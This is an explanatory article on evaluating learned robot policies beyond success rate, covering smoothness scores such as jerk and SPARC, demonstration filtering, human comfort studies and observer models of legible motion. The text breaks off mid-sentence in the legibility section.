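# Evaluating learned robot policies beyond success rate: smoothness, legibility, collision behaviour and the search for rare behaviours

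## What a success rate leaves out

A learned robot policy is a controller, trained from data, that turns sensor readings such as camera images and joint angles into motor commands. Engineers train it on demonstrations of the task or by letting the robot practise and scoring its attempts with a numerical reward. Most research on such policies reports a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed its task. Success rates are easy to compare across policies, but they don't measure how the robot moved, including whether the arm jerked, whether a bystander could tell where it was heading, or whether it knocked something over on the way.

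Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, compared two policies with nearly equal success rates. A two-armed robot had to pick up an energy bar and put it on a wooden tray. Both policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations. The team prepared ten starting arrangements, restored each one by eye with an image overlay, and ran each policy twice from each, in an order that kept the evaluator from knowing which policy was running. A run counted as a success if the bar ended on the tray and the tray on the table. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and policy B in 14. Using a uniform prior on each policy's true success rate, the team could not say that either was better. Under those assumptions, the probability that B's true rate is higher is a little over 60 per cent.

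A and B mostly failed in different ways. In six of A's seven failures, the robot failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. B picked the bar up in all 20 runs, but in its six failures the robot then moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. Each policy also failed twice on an arrangement that the other never failed on. On the successful runs, B was smoother than A by both of the team's measures, the number of peaks in the hand's velocity and SPARC (spectral arc length), a score based on the frequency content of the speed profile.

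The evidence for that last result is fairly weak. It compares 13 runs with 14, shown only as points on a plot, and excludes failed runs. There is a decent reason to exclude them, since a robot that hardly moves gets an excellent smoothness score. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which sets out diagnostics for large robot policies, counts low-motion failures separately to catch this. A bigger problem is that collisions with other items did not count as failures, so a run in which the arm shoved something aside could still count as a success.

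Even so, someone choosing between the two policies can learn a lot from how each one fails. A usually fails because the robot never lifts the bar or drops it. With B, the robot always holds the bar but sometimes carries it to the wrong place, which might be worse if the object were a cup of coffee. A developer would work on A's grasping and on what B does after the grasp.

The energy bar is not an unusual case. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) labelled about 2,300 recordings of real robots from 23 sources. A language model made the first pass, and people reviewed half of the labels. In 38.9 per cent of the successful runs, the robot did some harm (a collision, a spill, damage), had to retry a step, or both. The success label itself can also be unreliable. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) took 47 simulated runs that had been counted as successes at putting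 two mugs on two plates, and let the policy continue for one more second. The mugs stayed in place for the whole second in only 16 runs. In one run, the gripper was still holding a mug when the mug touched the plate, and then lifted it off again.

### Policies, rollouts and tasks

A simpler task helps to define the terms. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) simulates a seven-jointed arm beside a table with a T-shaped divider on it. The arm always starts from the same pose above the table and must move its hand to a target point under the divider, on the left or the right.

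The *policy* here is a small neural network. At each step it takes in 22 numbers (the joint angles, the position, orientation and velocity of the hand, the position of the target, and the offset between hand and target) and outputs seven, one small movement per joint. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy, from the starting pose until the arm reaches the target or fails. The *trajectory* is the record of the robot's positions during that rollout. Each target location defines one task, and the *task distribution* is the range of tasks the robot may meet, with the probability of each. Zhou and colleagues drew targets uniformly from two boxes, one on each side of the divider, each measuring roughly 45 by 50 by 35 centimetres.

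A success rate is the share of rollouts, over tasks drawn from a given distribution, whose trajectory ends at the target, so it depends on both the policy and the task distribution. Zhou and colleagues tested a hand-designed controller on the same arm, and it reached the target in under 15 per cent of runs. Every success was on the left, because on the right the forearm or elbow tended to catch on the divider. A tester who drew mostly left-hand targets would have reported a much higher success rate.

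### What training constrains

In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce the actions of a person or another controller performing the task. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines as learning from pairs of observation and demonstrated action. For a policy that outputs probabilities, training minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. This objective has no terms for jerk, clearance or legibility, so the policy picks up its behaviour on all three from the demonstrations.

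Careful demonstrators tend to produce a careful policy. But behaviour cloning treats every successful demonstration as equally good, so the policy reproduces the mixture of fast and slow, smooth and jerky motion in the data, as Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) assumes that cloned policies are slow mainly because human operators are slow when they steer a robot remotely, without a full view of the scene or a sense of touch.

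A policy trained only on successful demonstrations can still do harm. Navasardyan and colleagues trained a policy on successful simulated episodes of a robot putting objects in a basket. With their largest training set, it succeeded in 98.2 per cent of test rollouts, but in 32.5 per cent of them it hit something, dropped something or knocked something out of place. A random mix that included failed episodes did slightly better on both counts (99.0 and 30.7 per cent). Choosing the cleanest episodes helped most with the smallest training set, where it cut the rate of these harms from 40.1 to 31.9 per cent. The team had deliberately pushed and shaken the robot while collecting the data, so clumsy episodes were probably more common than they would be with patient human demonstrators. The exact rates probably won't hold for other datasets, but policies should still learn clumsy behaviour from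 successful demonstrations that contain it.

Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward to score the actions a policy tries, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that scored well. In the arm-reaching task, the reward depends on the distance from the hand to the target, so two trajectories that close that distance equally fast earn the same reward even if the joints tremble throughout one of them.

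In practice, leaving out smoothness tends to favour jerky motion. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) explain why in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy's actions to explore. Some of those rapid, noisy signals happen to earn high rewards, and the policy learns to reproduce them. The usual remedy is to penalise large differences between consecutive actions, but the penalty needs tuning because a weak one has little effect next to the other reward terms and a strong one interferes with the task.

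In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to follow recorded human movements, once with penalties on effort and abrupt control and once without. Removing the penalties raised success on unseen movements from 98.18 to 99.46 per cent, the highest rate in their comparison. It also nearly tripled the action rate (the average squared change from one action to the next), from 0.54 to 1.46, and they judged the resulting policy unfit to deploy.

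### Turning a trajectory into a number

A *behaviour measure* is a function b(τ, t) that takes a trajectory τ and a task t and returns a number for one quality. The task has to be there because some qualities depend on it: nobody can score how clearly a motion pointed to its goal without knowing the goal. Zhou and colleagues observe that many such measures share one form,

b(τ, t) = (1/L) ∫ V(x) ds

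where V(x) is the quantity of interest at point x on the path, ds is a tiny piece of the path, and L is the path's total length. In words: add up V along the path, weighting each piece by its length, then divide by the length of the whole. Setting V to 1 and skipping the division gives the path length itself. Setting V to the distance from the nearest obstacle gives average clearance, and setting it to the magnitude of the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) gives average jerk.

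Suppose the hand in the reaching task follows a path of three segments, with invented but plausible values:

| Segment | Length (m) | Clearance (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through open space above the table | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Past the edge of the divider | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| In to the target | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

For clearance, the sum is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.078. The path is 0.60 metres long, so b = 0.078 / 0.60 = 0.13 metres.

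The average clearance is 13 centimetres, even though the hand spent a sixth of its path two centimetres from the divider. If the arm first moved through another 30 centimetres of open space at the same 20-centimetre clearance, the average would rise to about 15 centimetres, but the close pass would be just as close. Dividing by length prevents a path from scoring high merely because it is long, but stretches with high clearance can still raise the score of a path that includes a dangerous one.

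The formula also weights by distance, not time. For speed, the same three segments give (0.15 + 0.01 + 0.08) / 0.60 = 0.40 metres per second. But the whole trip takes 2.1 seconds, so total distance divided by total time is about 0.29 metres per second. The two figures differ because the slow squeeze past the divider takes nearly half the time but covers only a sixth of the distance. Stopping for ten seconds would not change a path-weighted score. Some useful measures do not fit the formula, including the smallest clearance during the run and the number of times an object slipped.

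### Intentional and emergent behaviour

Zhou and colleagues sort behaviours by their relation to the training objective. A behaviour is *intentional* if the objective explicitly optimises it. In the reaching task, the final distance between hand and target is intentional because the reward depends on it. A behaviour is *emergent* if the objective neither rewards nor penalises it, as with the smoothness of the arm's motion in the same task. Smoothness might be good for some targets and poor for others because of the arm's geometry, chance in training, or the kind of function the network learns most easily. The same behaviour can be intentional under one objective and emergent under another. For example, smoothness was intentional for Jiang's humanoid until the penalties were removed from the reward.

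Emergent behaviour can be good. When Zhou and colleagues tried 2,000 targets on the arm trained by reinforcement learning, they found no run in which the hand misleadingly set off towards the wrong side of the divider. They had mostly expected this, because rewarding the arm for getting closer to the target discourages detours.

Their other learned policy behaved worse. It steered a simulated robot across a floor with obstacles, imitating paths that a planning program had produced. The researchers had smoothed those paths by repeatedly moving each point to the midpoint of its neighbours, as long as that caused no collision, which pulled the paths tight around the obstacles. The policy learned to pass just as close, which could cause collisions on a real robot with slightly imprecise motors. It also favoured routes to the left, an unintended bias that the team attributed to chance in the data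 or the training. They found both tendencies with RoCUS, a sampling method that looks for likely tasks that bring out a chosen behaviour.

Smoothness, legibility and collision behaviour affect people near the robot in different ways. Jerky motion is unpleasant and hard to anticipate, and rapid oscillation also wears out the hardware and can become a safety problem in severe cases, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the robot's goal can infer it from the motion. Someone who sees early that the arm is going for the left-hand cup can reach for the other one. Collision behaviour affects injury most directly, and speed matters as well as distance because a fast arm does more damage if it hits someone. A robot that scores well on one quality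 may not score well on another. Zhou and colleagues recall that before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company responsible had reportedly been working to make the ride smoother.

Researchers measure other things too. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) includes path length and time to completion, and *RoboEval* (2025) adds slips and coordination between two arms. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) score how precisely a robot keeps objects aligned, such as a peg entering a hole. They also note that having so many indicators makes it harder to give a single overall grade, because someone must first decide how to scale and weight them.

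## Smoothness: how it is computed and what the scores mean

Most smoothness scores for robots come from research on human movement, especially on recovery after a stroke. When a healthy adult reaches for a cup, the hand speeds up once and slows down once, so a graph of its speed has a single hump. After a stroke, the hand often speeds up and slows down several times. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* (Balasubramanian et al., 2015) defines smoothness as freedom from such interruptions, regardless of the movement's size or duration.

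Several popular scores depend on the movement's size or duration, so a robot can look smoother just because it moves slowly, or rougher just because the recording is long.

### Jerk, with and without units

The simplest score is the average size of the jerk over a movement of duration T:

mean jerk = (1/T) ∫ |d³x/dt³| dt

where x is the position of the hand. This is an average over time, unlike the path-weighted one in the previous section, so a pause lowers it. Mean jerk is in metres per second cubed, and it rises with abrupt starts, stops and turns. It also rises when the robot makes the same movement faster or over a longer distance.

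Dimensionless jerk removes the units:

dimensionless jerk = (T³ / v_peak²) ∫ |d²v/dt²|² dt

Here v is velocity, so its second derivative is the jerk, and v_peak is the highest speed. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm because the raw values run from hundreds to millions. Many also put a minus sign in front so that higher means smoother. The jerk values below omit the minus sign, so lower means smoother.

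T should be cubed in this formula, although some papers print the fifth power. Squared jerk is in m²/s⁶, and integrating it over time gives m²/s⁵. Dividing by squared speed, in m²/s², leaves 1/s³, so only T³ cancels the units. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015) print T⁵. *Comparison of Various Smoothness Metrics for Upper Limb Movements* (Bayle, Lempereur and colleagues, 2023) does too, although its text describes it as a power of three. *Estimating Movement Smoothness From Inertial Measurement Units* (Melendez-Calderon, Shirota and Balasubramanian, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2015 paper, prints T³. The fifth power is correct for a different version of the score, which divides by squared distance instead of squared speed. *Optimized Sensorimotor Activation Enhances the Control of Goal-Directed Aiming* uses that version.

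### A minimum-jerk reach

A standard model of a skilled reach is the movement that covers a distance D in time T with the least total squared jerk, starting and ending at rest. If s = t/T is the fraction of the time that has passed, the position is

x = D (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

Differentiating once gives the speed, which peaks halfway through at 1.875 D/T. Differentiating three times gives the jerk, (D/T³)(60 − 360s + 360s²). The integral of its square over the movement is 720 D²/T⁵. Putting both into the formula for dimensionless jerk gives

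T³ × (720 D²/T⁵) / (1.875 D/T)² = 720 / 1.875² = 204.8

D and T cancel, so the answer is 204.8 for every minimum-jerk reach, and its logarithm is 5.32. Mean jerk works out at about 23.1 D/T³, which does depend on both. For a reach of 30 centimetres:

| | Reach in 1 second | Reach in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (m/s) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Mean jerk (m/s³) | 6.9 | 0.87 |
| Dimensionless jerk, with T³ | 204.8 | 204.8 |
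| The same with T⁵ by mistake | 204.8 | 819.2 |

Doubling a movement's duration divides its mean jerk by eight, even though its shape stays the same. Using the mistaken fifth power causes an error in the opposite direction and makes the slower reach look four times worse.

Refai, Saes and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness metrics for reaching performance after stroke. Part 1*, simulated minimum-jerk reaches lasting from half a second to six seconds over distances of 20 to 70 centimetres, and dimensionless jerk stayed between 204.6 and 204.8. The natural logarithm of those values is about 5.3. Healthy adults making simple reaches come fairly close to this ideal, at about 6 according to Balasubramanian and colleagues.

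The choice between jerk scores can reverse a conclusion. Melendez-Calderon and colleagues show data from one stroke patient over 30 training sessions. The smoothness of the patient's movements got worse by root-mean-square jerk, stayed the same by mean absolute jerk, and improved by log dimensionless jerk. If the patient was getting faster, that could explain the disagreement, since faster movement raises any jerk score that has units.

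### Sensor noise and speed peaks

Robots and cameras usually record position, so computing jerk requires differentiating three times. With sampled data, this is done by adding four neighbouring positions with weights of 1, −3, 3 and −1, then dividing by the cube of the sampling interval. If each position has an independent random error of 0.1 millimetres, the error in the weighted sum is about 4.5 times as large. At 20 samples per second, the division turns this into a jerk error of about 3.6 m/s³, half the mean jerk of the one-second reach above. At 100 samples per second, the jerk error is about 450 m/s³, far larger than the real jerk.

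Differentiation has this effect because it multiplies each component of a signal by its frequency. Sensor noise extends to high frequencies and deliberate movement mostly doesn't, so every differentiation raises the share of noise. A low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, helps but does not fully solve the problem. Refai and colleagues added random noise to the speed of a simulated reach that peaked at 0.56 metres per second. The weakest noise they tried, 0.002 metres per second, shifted dimensionless jerk by at least 10 per cent. The strongest, 0.08 metres per second, raised the score from 205 to nearly ten million, or to about 380,000 after they filtered out everything above 20 cycles per second.

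Counting the peaks in the speed profile needs less differentiation:

number of peaks = number of times at which dv/dt = 0 and d²v/dt² < 0

An ideal reach has one speed peak. In a clean recording, the number of peaks doesn't depend on distance or duration, and the measure is easy to understand. But a barely visible dip between two peaks counts the same as a full stop, and noise creates false peaks wherever the speed is nearly constant. In simulations by Refai and colleagues, noise raised the count for a single-peaked reach to as many as 36. Bayle and colleagues found averages of three to six peaks when healthy people reached forward, even after filtering.

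### SPARC

Spectral arc length, or SPARC, is based on speed, so position data need only one differentiation. Any speed profile can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier spectrum gives the strength of each one. For a single smooth hump, nearly all the strength is at low frequencies and the spectrum falls away quickly. Stops and wobbles add bumps to the spectrum, which make the curve longer. SPARC is the length of that curve with a minus sign:

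SPARC = −∫₀^ωc √[ (1/ωc)² + (dV̂/dω)² ] dω, with V̂(ω) = V(ω)/V(0)

V(ω) is the magnitude of the spectrum at frequency ω. V(0) is the integral of speed over time, which is the distance travelled, so dividing by it keeps the size of a movement from affecting its score.

The cut-off ωc is the frequency beyond which V̂ stays below a threshold, up to a fixed maximum. Bayle and colleagues used the recommended threshold of 0.05 and maximum of 20 cycles per second. The cut-off has to adapt because slowing a movement narrows its spectrum. If a robot takes twice as long over the same motion, the spectrum becomes half as wide and the cut-off halves too, so the curve has the same length after division by ωc. An earlier version of the score fixed the cut-off at 20 cycles per second. Across the reaches simulated by Refai and colleagues, that version varied by 11 per cent and SPARC by 1 per cent.

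Good scores cluster around −1.4 because the curve has a minimum length. It drops from 1 to 0.05 as the rescaled frequency goes from 0 to 1, so it can't be shorter than a straight line between those points, which has length √(1 + 0.95²), or about 1.38. The simulated minimum-jerk reach scores −1.4, and healthy people reaching forward averaged about −1.44 in the study by Bayle and colleagues. *Measurement properties of movement smoothness metrics for upper limb reaching movements* (Cornec, Lempereur and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of −1.82 for 31 stroke patients, improving to −1.61 after a month of rehabilitation.

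SPARC is also less sensitive to noise. In the same simulations, it shifted by 10 per cent only when the noise was about thirty times as strong as the weakest level. Refai and colleagues started from 32 scores used in stroke research and recommended only SPARC. Even SPARC did not pass every test cleanly. They built movements out of two or more overlapping humps and gradually pulled the humps apart, which should make the score steadily worse. SPARC worsened steadily only for gaps longer than 0.2 seconds, and only when they widened the gap in fairly large steps. Their recommendation rests on mathematical criteria and simulated reaches, although *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review that recounts this evidence for a robotics audience, attributes it to criterion validity and reliability, among other things.

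Data from human movements mostly support the claim that SPARC depends less on duration than the other scores do. Bayle and colleagues recorded 768 movements by 32 healthy adults. The jerk scores and the peak count were strongly correlated with duration, while SPARC was not. Reaching forward was smoother according to SPARC, but the faster movement back was smoother according to all the other scores. Among the stroke patients, changes in SPARC had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in duration, compared with more than 0.8 for the jerk scores and the peak count. Some correlation is reasonable, because a patient whose hand stops less often will also finish the movement sooner.

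### Good reasons to change speed

A robot has to slow down before its fingers close on a cup, and its hand changes speed on contact with a box it is pushing. Any of these scores will count such changes as roughness, even though the task requires them. Similarly, Balasubramanian and colleagues note that even a skilled person may slow sharply at a particular point they have to pass through on the way to a target. They conclude that the smoothness of two different tasks can't simply be compared.

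Repetition also affects the score. In their example of moving back and forth between two targets, ten round trips score better on SPARC than twenty identical ones, because the calculation treats the whole recording as one long movement with many interruptions. They recommend cutting the recording at meaningful events, scoring each piece, and taking a weighted average of the scores. For a pick-and-place task, the pieces might be the reach, the carry and the retreat. But a robot that makes three equally smooth attempts at a grasp gets the same average as one that needs a single attempt, so an evaluator should count the attempts separately.

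Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested six policies for pushing a bowl of artificial fruit across a table. They computed SPARC only for the motion before the robot first touched the bowl, and left out runs in which it never did. One policy's scores ranged from −2.72 for its smoothest run to −11.13 for its roughest, and both runs succeeded. In the smoothest run, the hand reached the bowl almost at once and the robot finished the task in 4 seconds. In the roughest, the hand first moved back and forth in the air above the bowl, and the task took 15 seconds.

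The poor score reflects a real fault, because nothing in the task required the hand to hover. It also shows how much successful runs of one policy can vary. The absolute values are harder to interpret. Even −2.72 is far worse than the typical stroke patient's score, but approaching a bowl under camera guidance is a different task from pointing at a fixed mark.

### Choosing training data by smoothness

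*Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) proposes RINSE, which ranks demonstrations by smoothness before training to choose which ones a policy should learn from. The paper argues from the average squared error that behaviour cloning minimises. This error combines the gap between the policy's action and the average demonstrated action with the spread of demonstrated actions in the same situation. Training can shrink only the gap. If shaky demonstrations cause much of the spread, removing them should leave a clearer signal, but the policy will have fewer examples to learn from and may never see some situations.

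RINSE has two scores. SAL is a version of spectral arc length. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) splits a demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and measures how far the recorded motion strays from the curve. The splitting is meant to avoid penalising the abrupt changes that a grasp requires.

The reported gains are large on some tasks. On a simulated two-armed transport task, a policy trained on the 50 demonstrations with the best SAL scores, out of 300, succeeded 55 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent with all 300. On a real robot pushing a block, a policy trained on the best 100 of 200 demonstrations by TED score succeeded 88 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent with the full set and an average of 59 per cent with random sets of 100. Each policy had only 25 trials, so the gain over the full set is 22 successes against 17, which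 could well be chance. The advantage over the random sets is more convincing. On other tasks, filtering made little difference or reduced the success rate. On a simulated insertion task, for example, the policy succeeded 72 per cent of the time with the 50 demonstrations selected by SAL score and 76 per cent with all 300.

Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, asked whether these scores measure smoothness or just how long a demonstration took. The main data were 300 successful demonstrations of putting a can in place, taken from the public benchmark robomimic. Six people steered the robot, and the benchmark labels them as better, okay or worse operators. Bassi compared the 100 demonstrations from better operators with the 100 from worse ones using AUROC, the probability that a random demonstration from a better operator gets a better score than a random one from a worse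 operator. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

SAL reached 0.952, which looks excellent. But ranking by episode length alone, with shorter counted as better, reached 0.957. Worse operators took 304 time steps on average and better ones 143. Bassi then restricted the comparison to demonstrations of more and more similar length:

| Demonstrations compared | SAL | TED | Mean jerk | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
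| All 200 | 0.952 | 0.558 | 0.584 | 0.957 |
| 120 to 220 steps (98) | 0.793 | 0.653 | 0.862 | 0.801 |
| 130 to 190 steps (74) | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.906 | 0.753 |
| 140 to 175 steps (40) | 0.628 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.485 |

As length stops being informative, SAL's performance falls towards chance and mean jerk's improves. The minimum-jerk arithmetic suggests that mean jerk improves because moving slowly lowers it, which hides slow operators' shakiness until the durations match.

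The narrowest band contains only seven demonstrations by worse operators, and SAL's 95 per cent interval there runs from 0.378 to 0.856, but two other results support the finding. When Bassi instead divided SAL by episode length and used all 200 demonstrations, SAL's score fell to 0.582. The pattern also appeared on the insertion task, where SAL went from 0.898 to 0.480 and jerk from 0.431 to 0.896. Total path length was still a good indicator of skill in that task's narrowest band, at 0.887, although it had failed on the can task.

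All of those demonstrations had succeeded. To test whether smoothness can identify failures, Bassi used 3,900 machine-generated demonstrations of the can task, all 150 steps long, of which 716 succeeded. With length fixed, jerk scored 0.706, SAL 0.454 and TED 0.376, so TED tended to rate failures as better than successes. Bassi uses two recordings to show why. In the successful one, the arm made a large, decisive movement down to the can, which the fitted curve could not follow closely. In the failed one, the hand hovered while the gripper opened and closed repeatedly. The hand's movements were small but abrupt, which gave low TED and high jerk.

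On a smaller set of 200 demonstrations, made up of matched pairs of one success and one failure, every score, including jerk, ranked the failures above the successes. This set is an unusually hard test because the successes took longer and the demonstrations in each pair differed only near the end.

### Training on the chosen demonstrations

Bassi also trained policies on the better half of the machine-generated demonstrations according to each score, and compared them with policies trained on random halves and on a set of the same size without any selection. The main experiment used an ordinary behaviour-cloning network, trained ten times from different random starting points. A smaller experiment used a diffusion policy, trained five times. A diffusion policy produces a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

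| Training set | Success, behaviour cloning | Success, diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 716 successes | 89.2% | 54.4% |
| No selection | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| Random half | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| Lowest jerk | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Best SAL | 33.2% | not run |
| Shortest path | 31.0% | not run |
| Best TED | 24.0% | 9.2% |

With behaviour cloning, selecting by TED lowered the success rate by a third compared with a random half (p = 0.0001). Selecting by jerk or SAL made no clear difference with behaviour cloning, but with the diffusion policy, selecting by jerk nearly doubled the success rate (p = 0.0007 against a random half). Selecting by TED again gave the lowest success rate with the diffusion policy, though the difference could be due to chance.

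These training results cover one task, and the failures came from a machine, so human failures might look different. Bassi reimplemented TED from its published description, and this version may differ from the original code. The choice of action format may also have handicapped the diffusion policy. An earlier run with five repetitions suggested that every score did harm, but this no longer held for SAL and jerk with ten repetitions. The diffusion results still rest on five, so they are best treated as provisional.

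The audit weakens the explanation behind RINSE more than its results. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failed demonstrations, so a pool made up mostly of failures is outside the use they propose, but the operator comparison is within it. SAL may well have improved their policies by picking quick demonstrations from skilled people. They compared it with random subsets and with the full data, but not with keeping the shortest demonstrations, which would show whether the spectrum adds anything beyond length. TED is hardly related to length, so this objection doesn't apply to its real-robot result.

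### Why the audited score grows with duration

SAL in RINSE is not SPARC, although Kulkarni and colleagues treat the two as the same and cite clinical tests of SPARC in its support. Their formula is

SAL = −Σ √[ (f_k − f_{k−1})² + (L_k − L_{k−1})² ], with L_k = log(|V_k| + ε)

The sum runs over every frequency in the recording, V_k is the spectrum's strength at frequency f_k, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The formula uses the logarithm of the strength, does not divide by V(0) and has no adaptive cut-off.

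A recording of T steps yields about T/2 frequencies, so doubling its length doubles the number of terms in the sum. Most of those frequencies contain only faint noise, but on a logarithmic scale a jump from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. Each extra frequency therefore adds a similar amount to the sum, however weak the noise. For pure random noise, the expected jump between neighbouring frequencies is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

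In Bassi's averages, nearly all of the difference in SAL between the worse and better operators came from the number of frequencies. The worse operators' demonstrations averaged about 152 frequencies and a SAL of 100.4 (ignoring the minus sign), or 0.66 per frequency. The better operators' demonstrations averaged about 72 frequencies and a SAL of 44.9, or 0.63 per frequency. In a synthetic test, Bassi also ran one motion at half speed, and the slow copy scored worse on SAL than a copy with an extra correction before the grasp.

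Standard SPARC should largely avoid this fault. Its spectrum uses a linear scale, so a frequency a thousandth as strong as the strongest adds almost nothing, and the cut-off discards the faint tail. Refai's simulations and Bayle's recordings support this for single reaches. Bassi did not test SPARC on the robot demonstrations, and a long demonstration could still score badly for the same reason that twenty round trips score worse than ten. Extra attempts and pauses change the spectrum of the whole recording, so the advice to score each piece separately applies to SPARC too.

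### How people react to jerky and fast motion

Evidence that smoother motion makes people near a robot feel safer or more comfortable is mixed, partly because most experiments change other factors along with jerk. *Reduction of Heart Rate by Robot Trajectory Profiles in Cooperative HRI* (Kuehnlenz and Kuehnlenz, 2016) studied people's physiological responses while they worked with an industrial robot, and found minimum-jerk trajectories better than conventional ones.

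*A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018) compared human-like joint motion with another trajectory when a robot handed over objects. People rated how safe they felt at 4.1 on average with the human-like motion and 3.8 without it (p = 0.01). The test used 30 pairs of ratings, 15 each for a humanoid robot and an industrial arm, apparently from the same 15 people, so the p-value may be too low. For the humanoid alone, the ratings were 4.4 and 4.27, which was not a significant difference. The choice of robot affected ratings more than the motion did, with averages of 4.33 for the humanoid and 3.56 for the industrial arm.

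Slowing down does not always reassure people. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), people rated a robot as more hesitant (p < 0.001), weaker (p = 0.001) and rougher (p = 0.037) when it slowed while moving around a person. The difference in roughness was small, with average ratings ranging from 2.26 to 2.39 across the conditions. Reported workload did not change. Following the same profile more slowly lowers mean jerk, but braking halfway adds a dip in speed, which people may read as uncertainty.

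Other features of the motion can matter more than speed. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, had 48 people work beside a robot arm that either followed a fixed path or replanned its motion continuously. When the robot did not respond to their heart rate, people felt safer with the fixed path. Slowing it in response to heart rate reduced productivity and did not make them feel safer. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) varied speed, legibility and how much the robot's workspace overlapped with the person's. Only the overlap significantly affected comfort. Speed may have had no significant effect because the robot was fairly slow throughout.

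Speed did matter at very close range. In *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction*, people judged 15 motions of a soft robotic hand near or against their forearm. They ranked speed and closeness as the most important influences on how safe they felt, and they felt less safe as the motions got faster.

None of these experiments varied jerk while holding path, duration and distance fixed, so they don't show how much discomfort a given SPARC or jerk value causes. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) had 48 people repeatedly adjust the approach speed and stopping distance of a robot handing them objects, some more dangerous than others, until they found an acceptable combination. The same procedure could be adapted to let people adjust jerk, which would give developers a threshold they could use.

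### What to report beside a score

A smoothness score is hard to interpret without knowing which signal it comes from. The hand can move smoothly while an elbow shakes, and the commands a policy sends can be much rougher than the motion the motors produce. The sensor also matters. Melendez-Calderon and colleagues simultaneously recorded 250 arm movements by four stroke patients with cameras and wrist-worn accelerometers. SPARC values from the two had a correlation of −0.11, because small errors build up when software reconstructs speed from acceleration. They recommend against using SPARC on speeds obtained that way.

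A report should give the sampling rate because it greatly changes the noise in the jerk and limits what any score can detect. The robomimic demonstrations have 20 samples per second, so they contain no reliable information about vibration above 10 cycles per second. The report should also give the filter and its cut-off, for similar reasons. Bayle and Cornec both filtered out motion above 6 cycles per second before computing jerk, which is sensible for a human arm. On a robot, the same filter could remove the tremor that the evaluator wants to find. All the policies in a comparison need the same filter.

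Readers also need to know which segment was scored, for example "from the start to first contact", and how many runs were excluded because they never reached that event. The segment's duration should appear next to the score. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a fall in mean jerk from 6.9 to 0.87 m/s³ is a real improvement or only the result of the robot taking two seconds over the same reach instead of one.

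## Legibility: whether people can tell what the robot is about to do

A robot's reach can be perfectly smooth and still leave a bystander unsure which of two cups it will pick up. Smoothness can be scored from a recording of the motion alone, but scoring legibility also requires a model of the person watching, because what they infer depends on which goals they consider possible, how they expect the robot to move and where they are standing.

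### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued in 2013 that predictable motion, which matches what people expect, can conflict with legible motion, which makes the robot's intentions clear. Roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish the two by the direction of the observer's reasoning. To judge predictability, an observer who knows the goal imagines how the robot will reach it and compares that with the actual motion. Legibility depends on whether an observer who sees the start of the motion can infer the goal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, express the distinction in terms of probability, with predictable motion maximising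 P(motion | goal) and legible motion maximising P(goal | motion).

Handwriting shows the same difference. A friend would expect someone's diary to be written in a hurried scrawl, but may find it hard to read.

If there is only one plausible goal, predictable motion is also legible. Predictability and legibility conflict when two objects, such as cups, stand close together, because a direct reach for the right-hand cup starts out almost exactly like a direct reach for the left-hand one. Swinging the hand out to the right early makes the goal clear, but someone who already knew the goal would not expect the swing.

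### A model of the observer

Dragan and Srinivasa base their model on the principle of rational action, an idea from psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A cost function C measures how inefficient each path is, for example by its length. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost.

An observer would hardly be astonished by a path slightly longer than the best one, so the model leaves costlier paths possible but makes them exponentially less probable:

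P(path) ∝ exp(−C[path])

Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7.

Now suppose the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. To find how probable this partial path is for a given goal G, add up the probabilities of all complete paths that begin with it and end at G, then divide by the total for all paths from S to G. There are infinitely many such paths, so the model keeps only the cheapest one in each sum. If V_G(q) is the cost of the cheapest path from a point q to the goal G, the result is

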